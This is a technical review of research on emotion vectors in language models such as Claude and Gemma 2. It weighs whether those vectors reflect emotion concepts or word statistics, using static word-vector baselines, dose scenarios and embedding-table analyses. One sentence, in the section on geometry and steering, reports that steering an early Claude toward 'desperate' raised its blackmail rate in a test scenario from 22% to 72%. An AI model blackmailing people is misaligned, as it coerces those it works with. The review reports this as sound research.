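The emotion-word ban addresses a narrower possibility, that the vector for *sad* only records the presence of the word *sad*. Hollowell's check suggests that Claude reliably obeys this part of the instruction, but some synonyms still appear. One of the published calm stories describes a man's posture as *relaxed*, and a happy one describes a laugh as *delighted*. Both words are on the list of 171. The ban also allows other language that hints at the emotion, such as mentions of tight chests and steady breathing.

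Even when the stories used to derive a vector never name the emotion, the vector can still be closely tied to that name and related words. When the researchers projected each vector onto the model's vocabulary, the vector for *sad* raised the scores of *grief*, *tears* and *lonely*, and the vector for *desperate* raised those of *urgent* and *bankrupt*. A model with a concept of desperation should connect it to these words, but a system that had only learned which words occur together should produce the same result.

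The neutral clean-up removes the directions along which ordinary assistant dialogues vary most, which can include influences such as, perhaps, the difference between code and prose. It does little to control for emotional vocabulary, because the dialogues contain almost none and the removed directions are therefore unlikely to distinguish *sobbed* from *grinned*. The same applies to features of fiction that the dialogues lack. The clean-up reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the researchers report that their qualitative findings held without it.

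The researchers also tested the vectors on other documents, which addresses the worry that the vectors only fit quirks of Claude's stories. They ran the model over large public collections of documents and chatbot conversations, and the passages that activated each vector most illustrated the right emotion. Another of their probes failed this test, so passing it is informative. They had trained that probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On held-out dialogues, it identified the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content.

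Passing this test shows that a vector works outside the stories, but the ban on emotion words does not apply to ordinary documents, so a vector that only detects emotional vocabulary could pass too. The emotion's own name does not seem essential, since only 148 of the 3,420 most strongly activating documents contained it in Hollowell's repeat on Gemma 2. Related words could still account for much of the activation.

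Sofroniew and colleagues tried to reduce this influence with 12 messages from imaginary users, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, a user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's flat. The matching vector generally stood out for each message. This result rules out the explanation that each vector responds only to its own emotion's name, but the messages contain other strong cues. The message for *loving* includes *grateful*, which is also on the list of 171, and the one for *guilty* ends with the user feeling *terrible*. Because each emotion has only one message, its effect is also hard to separate from that of the scene's details.

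All 12 messages activated the vector for *loving*, including the one about the break-in. The researchers measured activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before Claude's reply. They suggest the model was preparing to respond with care. Activations at that point can therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

### Changing only the dose

Scenarios that vary a number are better evidence against a purely lexical explanation, because almost all of the wording stays the same. In one, the user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol [paracetamol] for my back pain", and the researchers vary X from safe to dangerous amounts. In a summary of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the *afraid* vector becomes more active as the dose rises towards life-threatening levels, while the *calm* vector becomes less active.

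In a second scenario, also examined layer by layer, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, has no pain left, and asks for help getting more. The smaller dose is safe, but the larger one could be fatal. At the digit where the two messages differ, the early layers show no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the vector for *terrified* is more active with the larger dose, and the gap is widest just before the reply. The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so a more frightened tone cannot explain the difference.

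An average of static word vectors can hardly produce this result. Let f be the direction for fear, and let x_1 to x_n be the static vectors of the n words in the message. The averaged vector's score for fear is

f · (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n.

If only the number changes, all the other words cancel, and the difference between the two scores is

f · (x_8000 − x_1000) / n.

The message has about 25 words, so the number contributes only about a twenty-fifth of the average. More importantly, in a message of the same length, changing the number from 1,000 to 8,000 would change the score by the same amount whether it described a Tylenol dose or steps walked. To get the Tylenol result from averaged word vectors, larger numbers would have to be closer to fear in general, and a longer walk would then score as more frightening too.

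This argument rules out an explanation in which each word contributes separately, but not every explanation based on text. Claude's training data probably contains many warnings in which large doses of this drug appear near *overdose* and *liver*. The model could have learned an association with the combination of drug and dose without representing what the overdose means for the person. A rise across a range of doses is harder to attribute to one memorised phrase, though warnings mention many different amounts.

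Three related tests support the conclusion that later layers combine words rather than adding up their separate associations:

- **Earlier context:** A user says that things in their marriage have been either really hard or really good, and then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. Across the identical description, early layers show little difference between the versions. In late layers, the vector for *happy* remains more active after *good*.
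- **Negation:** When a user is *not* feeling an emotion, its vector still activates at the emotion word in early layers. By the late layers, the activation has fallen to near zero.
- **Who feels what:** In 16 prompts, two people have different emotions. When the text later refers back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again in later layers, while the other person's stays low.

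Where the activations are measured also matters. In eight other prompts, vector activations just before the reply correlated at .87 with those during the reply, while activations at the end of the user's message correlated at .59. A rise in *afraid* could therefore partly represent the alarmed answer Claude is about to give. But Claude would still have to interpret the dose to give that answer, and in the second Tylenol scenario the difference had already appeared during the user's message.

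### Why the tests do not settle the geometry

The graded scenarios show that a situation can move the model's activations along the direction for *afraid*. The circumplex is a claim about the angles between 171 such directions, and those angles depend on the stories. Suppose that each emotion vector v_e is the sum of a part due to the typical vocabulary of its stories, w_e, and a part due to the situations in them, s_e. The dot product of the vectors for emotions e and g is then

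v_e · v_g = w_e · w_g + w_e · s_g + s_e · w_g + s_e · s_g.

Similar vocabulary could make the first term large, and similar situations could make the last term large. Changing the dose does not show which term makes *afraid* similar to *nervous*. The two Tylenol scenarios also involve only *afraid*, *calm* and *terrified*, which form 3 of the 14,535 pairs of emotions. Even perfect results for these three vectors would not show whether vocabulary produces the whole circle.

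Steering has a similar limitation. In one test scenario, adding the vector for *desperate* raised the blackmail rate of an early version of Claude from 22% to 72%. But a vector can affect behaviour whatever made it similar to other vectors, so this result doesn't explain the similarity.

Sofroniew and colleagues also generated dialogues in which both speakers had randomly assigned emotions, and extracted one set of vectors for the emotion of the person speaking and another for that of the other person. For the same emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the model represents the two roles differently. Yet the similarities among the 171 emotions were much the same in both sets, and in the vectors from the original stories. A researcher therefore cannot tell from this pattern of similarities whether a vector represents the speaker's own emotion or someone else's.

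The dialogues also provide some evidence that the geometry does not depend on story form, but they are not independent of the stories. They use the same 171 emotion words and 100 topics, and a model wrote them under a similar instruction not to state the emotions directly. Agreement between the two sets could come from how models write about those emotions in either format.

The published stories show why the researchers warned of a bias towards stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. In two of the five nervous stories and one of the guilty stories, a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. A character's jaw goes slack in two of the five surprised stories. Hearts race in stories about both fear and surprise. Characters in the calm stories breathe evenly and work with steady hands.

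Stock expressions like these could affect the whole geometry. If Claude gives fear and surprise the same physical signs, their vectors may be closer as a result, which could help explain why they share the largest cluster. A contrast between racing hearts and steady breathing could also contribute to an arousal axis. Five stories per emotion are too few to show how common such expressions are across the full set, but averaging over 1,200 stories would not remove the ones Claude uses repeatedly, because averaging cancels only details that vary at random.

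Sofroniew and colleagues treated the geometry as a sanity check, not as their main evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts. They did not find it especially surprising, and expected that a simple embeddings model, applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure.

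## The story test repeated with static word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the story procedure with static word vectors in place of Claude's activations to test the claim that the emotion vectors encode emotion concepts rather than emotion words. If static vectors can identify the emotion in a story that never names it, the information must come from the story's other words.

### Two directions built from word vectors

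Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Barenholtz took 709 stories about 12 emotions from a public replication set by Foluso Ogunlana. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote them from the original prompt, which banned emotion words. Barenholtz set aside the stories on 25 topics for testing and built his directions only from stories on the other topics. A direction that reflected only the subject matter of the training stories would therefore do badly on the test.

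He represented each story by x, the average of its words' static vectors. The story direction for an emotion e is

d_e = (mean of x over training stories about e) − (mean of x over the other training stories).

As with the Tylenol messages, a story's score is the average of its words' scores, so the method amounts to a weighted word list. Words typical of stories about e get high weights, and so do words that people use in similar ways.

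The word direction is the static vector for the emotion's name, so no stories are needed to compute it. The ban should keep that name out of the stories, so a story's score on the direction for *afraid* depends on how similar its other words are to *afraid* in ordinary text. For GloVe, that text was 6 billion tokens from Wikipedia and news reports.

| Static vectors | Direction | AUC | 12-way accuracy |
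|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Story | 0.838 | 41.5% |
| GloVe | Word | 0.752 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | Story | 0.873 | 48.4% |
| Word2Vec | Word | 0.779 | 33.0% |
| fastText | Story | 0.876 | 51.1% |
| fastText | Word | 0.802 | 31.4% |

The AUC measures how well a direction separates stories about its own emotion from stories about the other 11. Accuracy is the share of stories the method assigns to the right emotion. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion in the test stories would be right 11.2% of the time. The story directions are about five or six times as accurate as uniform guessing, and the word directions are three to four times as accurate.

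Barenholtz concludes that the vectors for the emotion words alone reproduce most of the result. That holds for AUC, where the word directions' margin over chance is 75 to 80% of the story directions' margin. For accuracy, it is only 54 to 62%.

The two measures differ because a coarse distinction is enough for a good AUC. Suppose that six of the 12 emotions were pleasant, each emotion had the same number of stories, and a direction detected only valence. It would separate its own emotion perfectly from the six of opposite valence but do no better than chance against the five of the same valence. Its AUC would be (6 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/11, or 0.77, but a method using valence alone would name the right emotion only one time in six, or 17%. The word directions' AUCs are close to what valence alone could produce, but their accuracy of 28 to 33% suggests that they also carry some information beyond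 valence.

The story directions still do reliably better, plausibly because fiction has its own vocabulary for emotion. A frightened character in a short story may have sweaty palms, but a news report that uses the word *afraid* is unlikely to mention them.

### Why banning a word leaves its vocabulary

Barenholtz uses the story that Sofroniew and colleagues published for *desperate* to illustrate the problem. It describes a man who is facing arrest and has lost his job, and whose wife has left him. The story contains many of the words that usually accompany *desperate*, but not the word itself.

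The ban removes little from a story's average similarity to an emotion word such as *desperate*. If every word vector has length 1, the similarity of *desperate* to itself is 1, so using it once in a 100-word story adds 1/100 to the average. Five other words with a similarity of 0.2 together add just as much. The ban may even encourage such words, since a writer who can't call a character desperate has to show it through debts, pleas and threats.

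Banning these words too would not fully solve the problem. A story about a man facing arrest has to mention the arrest somehow, and almost any way of doing so will use words that tend to appear in texts about trouble. Eventually, the situation can't be described without the words being removed. Keeman found that a sentiment tool based on a word list responded to narrative words such as *death* and *died*, even in vignettes without emotion words.

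Researchers had worked with texts of this kind for years. In a 2018 competition, the organisers deleted an emotion word from each tweet, and the entrants' systems had to predict which emotion it had expressed. According to *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018), the deleted words included *sad*, *happy*, *disgusted*, *surprised*, *angry*, *afraid* and their synonyms. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the winning system, which reached a macro F1 of 0.71 over six emotions. The F1 score for an emotion combines the fraction of the system's predictions of that emotion that are correct with the fraction of that emotion's tweets that the system identifies. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the emotions.

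The winning system used language models that process words in context. Its success shows that the rest of a tweet often reveals the emotion, but it doesn't show whether the individual words are enough. Barenholtz's result shows that in short stories, individual words provide much of the information needed to identify the emotion.

### The same check on human comments

A language model may repeat stock expressions, which could make its stories unusually easy to classify. Barenholtz therefore also ran the test on human writing. He used *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments. Human raters labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral.

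For each emotion, Barenholtz subtracted the average vector of all other training comments from the average for that emotion, and cleaned the result using neutral comments. The mean AUC on test comments was 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the word vectors.

He then removed every comment that contained an emotion word from both the training and the test data. His list of 244 words included the 27 labels, their synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet, and related forms. This removed about a quarter of the comments but barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.791 to 0.783 for GloVe, from 0.804 to 0.794 for Word2Vec and from 0.818 to 0.811 for fastText. Most of the signal therefore does not come from the emotion words.

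Demszky and colleagues' list of the words most strongly associated with each emotion suggests where the signal comes from. The top two words are *lol* and *haha* for amusement, and *died* and *rip* for grief. *Cake* is among the top five for excitement, probably because Reddit users congratulate one another on their "cake day", the anniversary of joining the site. A weighted word list can use *cake* to detect excitement even though the word has nothing to do with emotion.

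Several features of this collection favour a method based on words:

- **Length:** The comments are only 3 to 30 tokens long, so a single *lol* can make up a large part of the average.
- **Labels:** The raters saw each comment without its author or the forum it came from, so they had to rely on its wording. They agreed most about emotions with obvious verbal markers, such as gratitude and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness, which have few.
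- **Comparison texts:** Barenholtz compared each emotion with all other comments, including neutral ones. Part of the AUC may therefore come from separating emotional comments from unemotional ones.

The check shows that his finding is not limited to model-written stories, but it leaves open whether words would do as well on longer human texts in which the emotion depends on events.

### What the baseline's success establishes

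Correctly classifying stories that contain no banned words was meant to be evidence for emotion concepts rather than emotion words. Averaged static vectors also classify many of these stories correctly, so correct classification alone gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Claude may still identify emotions differently from the baseline. A person who follows the plot of the *desperate* story can reach the same answer as a program that detects words like *arrest*. Barenholtz accepts this, and also notes that averaged vectors cannot test graded scenarios such as the Tylenol doses and that no baseline of this kind can address the steering experiments. His criticism therefore applies to one part of Sofroniew and colleagues' evidence.

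Barenholtz reports no score for Claude or any other language model on the 709 stories, so it is hard to say how much of a model's performance the baseline explains. The baseline's accuracy of 41 to 51% would account for most of the accuracy of a probe on a model's activations if the probe reached 55%, but only about half if it reached 95%.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) compared a model with a word baseline on the same texts. They used 4,000 short, human-written descriptions of situations, divided equally among ten emotions, and kept a fifth for testing. The best linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, identified the right emotion 63.6% of the time. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's embedding table reached 54.5%. Chance was 10%, so TF-IDF's margin over chance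 was 83% of the best probe's.

With 800 test descriptions, the remaining nine points are unlikely to be noise, so the model's layers add something. However, Bollepally and colleagues left the emotion words in the descriptions. One description labelled *afraid* begins "I was scared", while one labelled *angry* describes only someone breaking the writer's window with a soccer ball. Removing the emotion words might lower the word counts' score more than the model's, which could widen the gap.

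A word baseline can also fail on negation and sarcasm, which stories like these rarely test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word counts detected toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's safeguards with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98. They did less well on sentiment, which the paper attributes to sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". Averaged static vectors have the same weakness. A story written to convey a single emotion has little need for sarcasm or misleading wording, so it gives a model few chances to outperform a word list.

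### From classification to the circumplex

Barenholtz's stories differ from the original ones in ways that could raise or lower the score. A small model may rely more on stock expressions than Claude does, which would help the baseline. His 12 emotions are also easier to tell apart than the original 171, which include many near-synonyms. But he had only about 59 stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study, and a larger set might have produced better directions. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUC of word counts for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. A closer repeat could use the full-size set of Claude-written stories that Hollowell generated.

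Barenholtz's test also measures classification rather than arrangement. If 12 emotion vectors were all equally far apart, every pair would have a cosine similarity of −1/11 after subtracting their mean. Each story could still lie closest to the vector for its own emotion, so accuracy could be 100%, but there would be no circumplex because *joy* would be no closer to *delight* than to *grief*. Barenholtz did not report principal components for the emotion directions or compare them with human ratings. His results therefore show that static vectors can identify many emotions in stories, but not that they arrange emotions as Claude does.

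In real data too, probes can recover much of the information about specific emotions even when it isn't prominent in the overall arrangement of the activations. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ran seven small language models on 36,308 GoEmotions comments, each with a single label, and recorded the models' activations after a prompt asking for the emotion. Linear probes recovered the 28 labels (27 emotions and neutral) with a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40. But k-means clustering of the same activations gave the clearest division at two groups in every model, and these largely separated positive from negative comments.

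Even if averaged vectors had failed the story test, an explanation based on word use would still have been possible. Averaging discards word order, so "the dog frightened the man" and "the man frightened the dog" get the same vector. A slightly richer method could learn that certain pairs or sequences of words tend to appear in stories about fear, without representing the character's situation. Barenholtz acknowledges that his baseline probably understates what relations between words can provide.

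### Static vectors as a reporting standard

Barenholtz proposes that researchers who decode something from a language model should also report how well static vectors do on the same items. They should then describe how large the model's advantage is and whether it reflects finer distinctions of the kind word associations already provide or a different type of structure. He bases this distinction on his work on places and historical figures, where much of the language models' advantage lay in assigning items to the right country or century rather than in ordering them within it.

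A language model that was better than static vectors only at telling *afraid* from *nervous* might just have learned richer word associations. A different kind of advantage would show up in texts where the usual vocabulary suggests the wrong emotion, such as a cheerful account of a dangerous overdose or a description of a funeral where the mourners feel mostly relief. Barenholtz's parallel test of a "pain direction" could be compared with language-model results on the same sentences, and the models separated pain from intense positive experiences more clearly than static vectors did.

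Measuring the size of an advantage is less simple than subtracting one score from another. Suppose the baseline and the model each classify 60 of 100 stories correctly, but only 45 of these are the same stories. The difference between their scores is zero, even though the model gets 15 stories right that the baseline gets wrong. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the model's representation R:

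gain = performance(B and R) − performance(B).

This comparison measures what the model adds to the baseline, without penalizing it for lacking information that the baseline already has. In the example, a probe with access to both could classify around 75 stories correctly, 15 more than with the baseline alone.

Hewitt and colleagues found that this method and plain subtraction gave different results for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Subtraction had suggested that this information fades in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa, but with their method, the part missing from the word vectors persisted. For sentiment, the closest of their five properties to emotion, the two methods gave nearly the same results. In the first contextual layer of ELMo, another early language model, the gain was 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 bits by their method. Plain subtraction may therefore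 be adequate for emotion too, but both models are much older and smaller than those in the emotion studies.

Neither method shows whether a model uses the information. Iyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a model "represents" an emotion should specify whether the information can be decoded, organises the geometry or affects what the model does. The static baseline is most relevant to claims about decoding. It needs no access to the model, and Barenholtz has published code that runs it on any labelled set of texts. Researchers who study closed models could therefore make the comparison possible by releasing their stories.

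## What Gemma 2 holds before any layer runs

Barenholtz used word vectors to identify emotions in stories, but he did not map how those emotions were arranged. In two papers published in September and October 2026, Hollowell mapped the arrangement of emotions in the embedding table of Google's Gemma 2 and compared it with the geometry deeper in the same model.

### The same procedure on six open models

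The September paper studies the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained only to predict text. Hollowell kept every choice that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed and used his own full-size set of new stories written by Claude. Because Claude wrote the stories, the geometry can't come from Gemma recognising its own phrasing, but the words Gemma reads still depend on Claude's habits.

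At layer 31 of 46, PC1 explains 26.7% of the variance, PC2 13.4% and PC3 11.6%. On the 45 words with human ratings, PC1 correlates with valence at .72 and PC2 with arousal at .67. Resampling those words gives 95% intervals of .54 to .85 and .48 to .80, which include Claude's figures of .81 and .66. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because he required each axis to hold up at different depths and with different numbers of emotion words, and arousal failed both tests.

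The October paper covers three sizes of Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. Hollowell registered his main predictions before extracting vectors from the five new models. He again extracted the vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers. All six models have a valence axis and a weaker arousal axis, and the pairwise similarities among each model's 171 vectors are almost the same across models. In nine comparisons between models, the similarities matched at .992 to .996. Resampling the stories for a single model nearly always gave a match of at least .998.

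The close agreement among these six models does not amount to six independent confirmations, because the models come from one developer, split text into the same tokens and have related training data. They also processed exactly the same stories.

### Emotion vectors without a forward pass

The embedding-table baseline follows the same steps but skips the forward pass, the computation that takes a text through a model's layers. For the neutral clean-up, Hollowell used the embedding vectors of 500 neutral dialogues. The top three components of these vectors account for half of their variance.

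Because the tokens are only averaged, a formula can show exactly where the result comes from. Let p_e(t) be the average share of token t in the stories about emotion e, p(t) its average share over all emotions, and x_t its vector in the embedding table. Before the clean-up, the emotion vector is

v_e = Σ_t [p_e(t) − p(t)] x_t.

The differences in brackets come entirely from Claude's stories, and only the x_t come from Gemma. If Claude used every word equally often in stories about *afraid* and *nervous*, the two vectors would be identical whatever Gemma had learned. Even a table with no knowledge of words would produce some geometry. If the x_t were random directions of length 1, nearly at right angles to each other, the dot product of two emotion vectors would be roughly

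v_e · v_g ≈ Σ_t [p_e(t) − p(t)] [p_g(t) − p(t)],

which simply measures how far the two sets of stories favour the same words. A trained table adds the knowledge that, for example, *sobbed* is similar to *wept*.

The results for the 27B base model, after clean-up, are as follows.

| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and valence ratings | .48 | .72 |
| PC2 and arousal ratings | .18 | .67 |
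| Variance on PC1 and PC2 | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Match with layer 31's pairwise similarities | .88 | 1 |
| Agreement with layer 31's ten families | .48 | .69 between random seeds |
| Cosine similarity of *afraid* and *scared* | .960 | .987 |
| Cosine similarity of *joyful* and *happy* | .916 | .977 |

Much of the geometry is therefore available from word counts and a fixed vector for each token. Pairwise similarities in the embedding table account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in those at layer 31 (.88 squared is .77). The families also match fairly well. Hollowell compared the embedding table with one particular grouping of the layer-31 vectors and found an agreement of .48. That is not far below the .55 for Claude's ten published families, while groupings from other random seeds matched the same one at .62 on average. The .69 in the results table is the average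 agreement between layer-31 groupings that start from different seeds, and the lowest such agreement was .47.

The arrangement changes little toward its later form in the early layers. Its match with layer 31 averages .89 over the first 12 layers and .90 over the next ten, then rises to .98 across layers 22 to 26 and to .999 after that. Hollowell concludes that the first twenty-odd layers preserve structure already present in the embedding table. This is plausible but not proven by these figures, because two arrangements that each match a third at .88 could match each other at only .55. Comparing the table directly with the early layers would test this.

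Averaging over many tokens matters because it pools the slight pleasantness or unpleasantness of every word in the story, while a single token's embedding carries only that token's associations. Hollowell contrasts his result with a 2025 study by Jingxiang Zhang and Lujia Zhong, whose emotion probes did no better than chance on the embedding of a text's last token.

Arousal is the exception. Its correlation of .18 corresponds to about 3% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 45% at layer 31. With only 45 words, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −.12 to .45, so this result alone doesn't rule out a moderate arousal axis in the table. Larger sets of ratings make one less likely. Hollowell repeated the comparison in all six models with two newer collections, which rate 161 and 126 of the 171 words. The table's arousal correlations fell to between .00 and .09, while its valence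 correlations stayed between .49 and .52.

Training adjusts Gemma 2's embedding table together with its layers. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, explain that many models use one table both to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens. Gemma 2 does this, so its table has adapted both to what the layers need as input and to what they produce as output. The table could hold emotional distinctions that a method like GloVe would not learn from the same text, so it cannot replace independent word vectors as a measure of co-occurrence alone.

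### How much depends on the clean-up

The valence result for the smaller models appears only after the neutral clean-up. In the table below, results are "raw" before this step and "cleaned" after it. The last column for each axis gives the cleaned result two-thirds of the way through the network.

| Model | Valence: raw table | Valence: cleaned table | Valence: layers | Arousal: raw table | Arousal: cleaned table | Arousal: layers |
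|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | .030 | .485 | .711 | .195 | .125 | .499 |
| 2B tuned | .029 | .485 | .764 | .193 | .128 | .363 |
| 9B base | .063 | .507 | .715 | .315 | .150 | .577 |
| 9B tuned | .074 | .500 | .777 | .325 | .174 | .554 |
| 27B base | .378 | .479 | .720 | .282 | .179 | .668 |
| 27B tuned | .380 | .479 | .772 | .288 | .178 | .578 |

The clean-up cannot have added valence to the vectors, because it only removes directions and uses neither the emotion stories nor the human ratings to choose them. But it can change which direction is the first principal component (PC1). In the 2B and 9B models, the raw vectors vary most along a direction unrelated to valence, which Hollowell suspects reflects general properties of the tokens, such as their frequency. Once the clean-up removes such directions, a valence axis becomes PC1.

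A valence direction exists in all six tables, but it is the leading difference between raw emotion vectors only in the 27B models, and only moderately there. Hollowell suggests that the 27B models differ from the smaller ones because the general directions may be weaker in the 27B table or valence may take up more of its variance, but he tested neither explanation. The step matters much less at layer 31 of the 27B base model, where the valence correlation is .68 without it and .72 with it.

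The clean-up also sharpens the contrast between valence and arousal. It lowers the table's arousal correlation in every model, by about half in the 9B models. The raw 9B values, .315 and .325, are just above .29, the usual threshold for statistical significance with 45 words. That threshold is somewhat lenient here because Hollowell chooses each axis's sign to agree with the ratings, which rules out negative correlations. Even so, without the clean-up, a researcher would report that the 9B tables hold a little arousal and almost no valence on their leading components, the reverse of the headline result.

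### Predicting an emotion in one model from another

Hollowell also tested whether the arrangement in one model predicts the arrangement in another. Two models' vectors have different lengths and coordinates (2,304 numbers per vector at 2B and 4,608 at 27B), so he fitted a map between them. The map may rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors and rescale it by a single factor, but it may not stretch some directions more than others. If v_e and w_e are the vectors for emotion e in the two models, it uses the rotation Q and scale s that minimise

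Σ_e ‖s Q v_e − w_e‖².

He fitted the map on four-fifths of the emotions and applied it to the rest. A prediction succeeds if the nearest of the second model's 171 vectors is the one for the correct emotion. The map has no parameter for any individual emotion, so it can succeed only if the two models arrange the emotions similarly.

All 171 predictions from the 2B base model to the 27B base model were correct. Across all 15 pairs of models, each fitted in one direction, 2,564 of 2,565 predictions were correct. Guessing would be right about once in 171 attempts.

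After Hollowell removed the circumplex plane (PC1 and PC2) from each model, 96.5% of predictions from 2B base to 27B base still succeeded. When he kept only two components of the 2B vectors, the correct emotion typically ranked 17th. With ten components, 74% of predictions succeeded. The test therefore depends on many small distinctions between emotions, most of them unrelated to PC1 and PC2.

The maps between models also work without any layers. Hollowell refitted them on the cleaned embedding-table vectors for all 30 ordered pairs of models, and every prediction succeeded. The predicted vectors were only slightly further from their targets than before, with median cosine similarities of .94 to .96 instead of .97 to .98.

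This perfect score is surprising because Lee and colleagues did not find close agreement among the same three sizes of Gemma 2 when they compared how each table arranges 20,000 random tokens. Sizes within the GPT-2 family did agree closely. The formula for v_e is one likely reason the emotion vectors match anyway. All six models were given the same stories, so the differences in word use are identical for every model, and these can make the vectors match even if the tables arrange many tokens differently. It may also matter that the clean-up removes some directions in which the tables differ, and that random tokens include many word fragments and foreign words that rarely occur in English stories.

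To reduce the effect of shared stories, Hollowell split the 100 topics into two sets of 50 and built the first model's vectors from one set and the second model's from the other. Success fell to 87 to 92%. Most of this drop seems to come from changing the topics rather than the model, since a model matched against itself across the two sets reached 88 to 92%.

He then ran the test on the same two sets of topics with a bag-of-words baseline, which represents each emotion by the words in its stories and ignores their order. It uses no embedding vectors, layers or fitted map. It matched 87.7% of emotions in one direction and 88.3% in the other, and removing single-word emotion names made no difference. Word use alone therefore distinguished most of the 171 emotions, including many near-synonyms, whereas Barenholtz had tested only 12.

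Having 600 stories per emotion in each half helps. A single story may not reveal whether its character is *uneasy* or *unnerved*, but a small difference in how Claude writes about the two becomes reliable over hundreds of stories. Hollowell accepts that the baseline limits what the test can show. A shared concept of each emotion would explain success across models, but so would the models all registering Claude's choice of words.

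However, the bag-of-words baseline does not explain the axes. Hollowell used it only to match emotions, and neither that task nor classifying stories requires arranging emotions by valence. For the axes, the relevant comparison is still between the embedding table and the layers.

### Whether valence is lexical and arousal situational

Hollowell describes Gemma's emotion geometry as "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus", but attributes most of arousal's strength to the layers. He suggests this may be because valence is lexical, carried by individual words, while arousal is situational, depending on what is happening. He says his tests cannot show whether this explanation is right.

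The idea has some intuitive appeal because words such as *smile* and *funeral* are pleasant or unpleasant in most contexts, but *still* suggests calm in "her hands were still" and not in "her hands were still shaking". An embedding table has one vector for both uses, but the layers can use context to distinguish them. The results for arousal in the 27B base model also fit the idea. Before layer 27, arousal correlates best with PC1 or PC3, and its correlation with PC2 changes sign. The correlation with PC2 becomes stable only from layer 27 onward.

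But a model needs only the neighbouring words to tell the two uses of *still* apart. It need not represent the situation of the person whose hands are described. The layers could build an arousal axis by working out word senses and common phrases. A stronger arousal axis in the layers than in the embedding table therefore shows that context matters, but not that the model represents situations.

The predictions from words' nearest neighbours showed that individual words also carry arousal, even when it is missing from the leading components. Hollowell cites *The principals of meaning* by Hollis and Westbury (2016) as a precedent for this pattern in static word vectors. A low correlation between arousal and PC2 can therefore mean that arousal lies in other directions. In Gemma's cleaned embedding table, PC2 mostly follows something other than arousal, though it is not a weak component.

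Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for chosen directions in the embedding tables of Gemma 3, the next generation of the model. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as *kind* to *cruel*, by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites:

d = (1/10) Σ_j (a_j − b_j) / ‖a_j − b_j‖,

where a_j and b_j are the vectors for the two words in pair j. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at .3 to .7. Three principal components then captured 40 to 55% of the variance across the scales, and they resembled the factors that Osgood had found in human ratings: evaluation, potency and activity.

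Activity, the contrast between active and passive things, is close to arousal. If it can be read from Gemma 3's embedding table, arousal is unlikely to be completely absent from Gemma 2's. The comparison is loose, because most of the words were not emotions and the researchers' choice of scales influenced which components could appear. It still suggests a fairer test of the lexical account, which would be to build an arousal direction from pairs such as *frantic* and *calm* and check whether the vectors for the 171 emotions in Gemma 2's table fall along it in the right order.

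Measuring arousal on PC2 alone is a problem in the layers too. Arousal's correlation with PC2 ranges from .36 to .67 across the six models, but PC2 and PC3 together predict arousal almost equally well in all of them, at .73 to .75. The models therefore differ mainly in how they divide arousal between the two components. In the 2B base model, the PC2 correlation rises from .50 at layer 17 to .66 at layer 18. The gain from the embedding table to the layers also varies by model. It is much larger for arousal than for valence in the 27B base model (.49 against .24), but slightly smaller in the tuned 2B model (.24 against .28).

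The stories may also favour one axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the valence direction recovered from a model depends on which model wrote the stories. Claude's prompt asked for emotion to be shown through behaviour and bodily sensations, which may spread arousal over many expressions, from pacing to a held breath, while valence remains visible in the general tone. With stories by other writers, the same embedding table might appear to hold more arousal or less valence.

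It is also unclear whether the layers strengthen the valence information in the table or build something new. In a model like Gemma, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the table's contribution can in principle persist to layer 31. But average activations grow about twentyfold in length between the first layer and layer 31, and the later valence axis could point in a different direction that happens to match the same ratings. Hollowell proposes measuring the angle between the two directions and how much of the variation among emotions at the later layer lies along the table's valence direction. Testing whether the later axis depends on the earlier one would require altering activations along the table's direction and checking whether valence changes in later layers.

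## How the list of emotion words moves the axes

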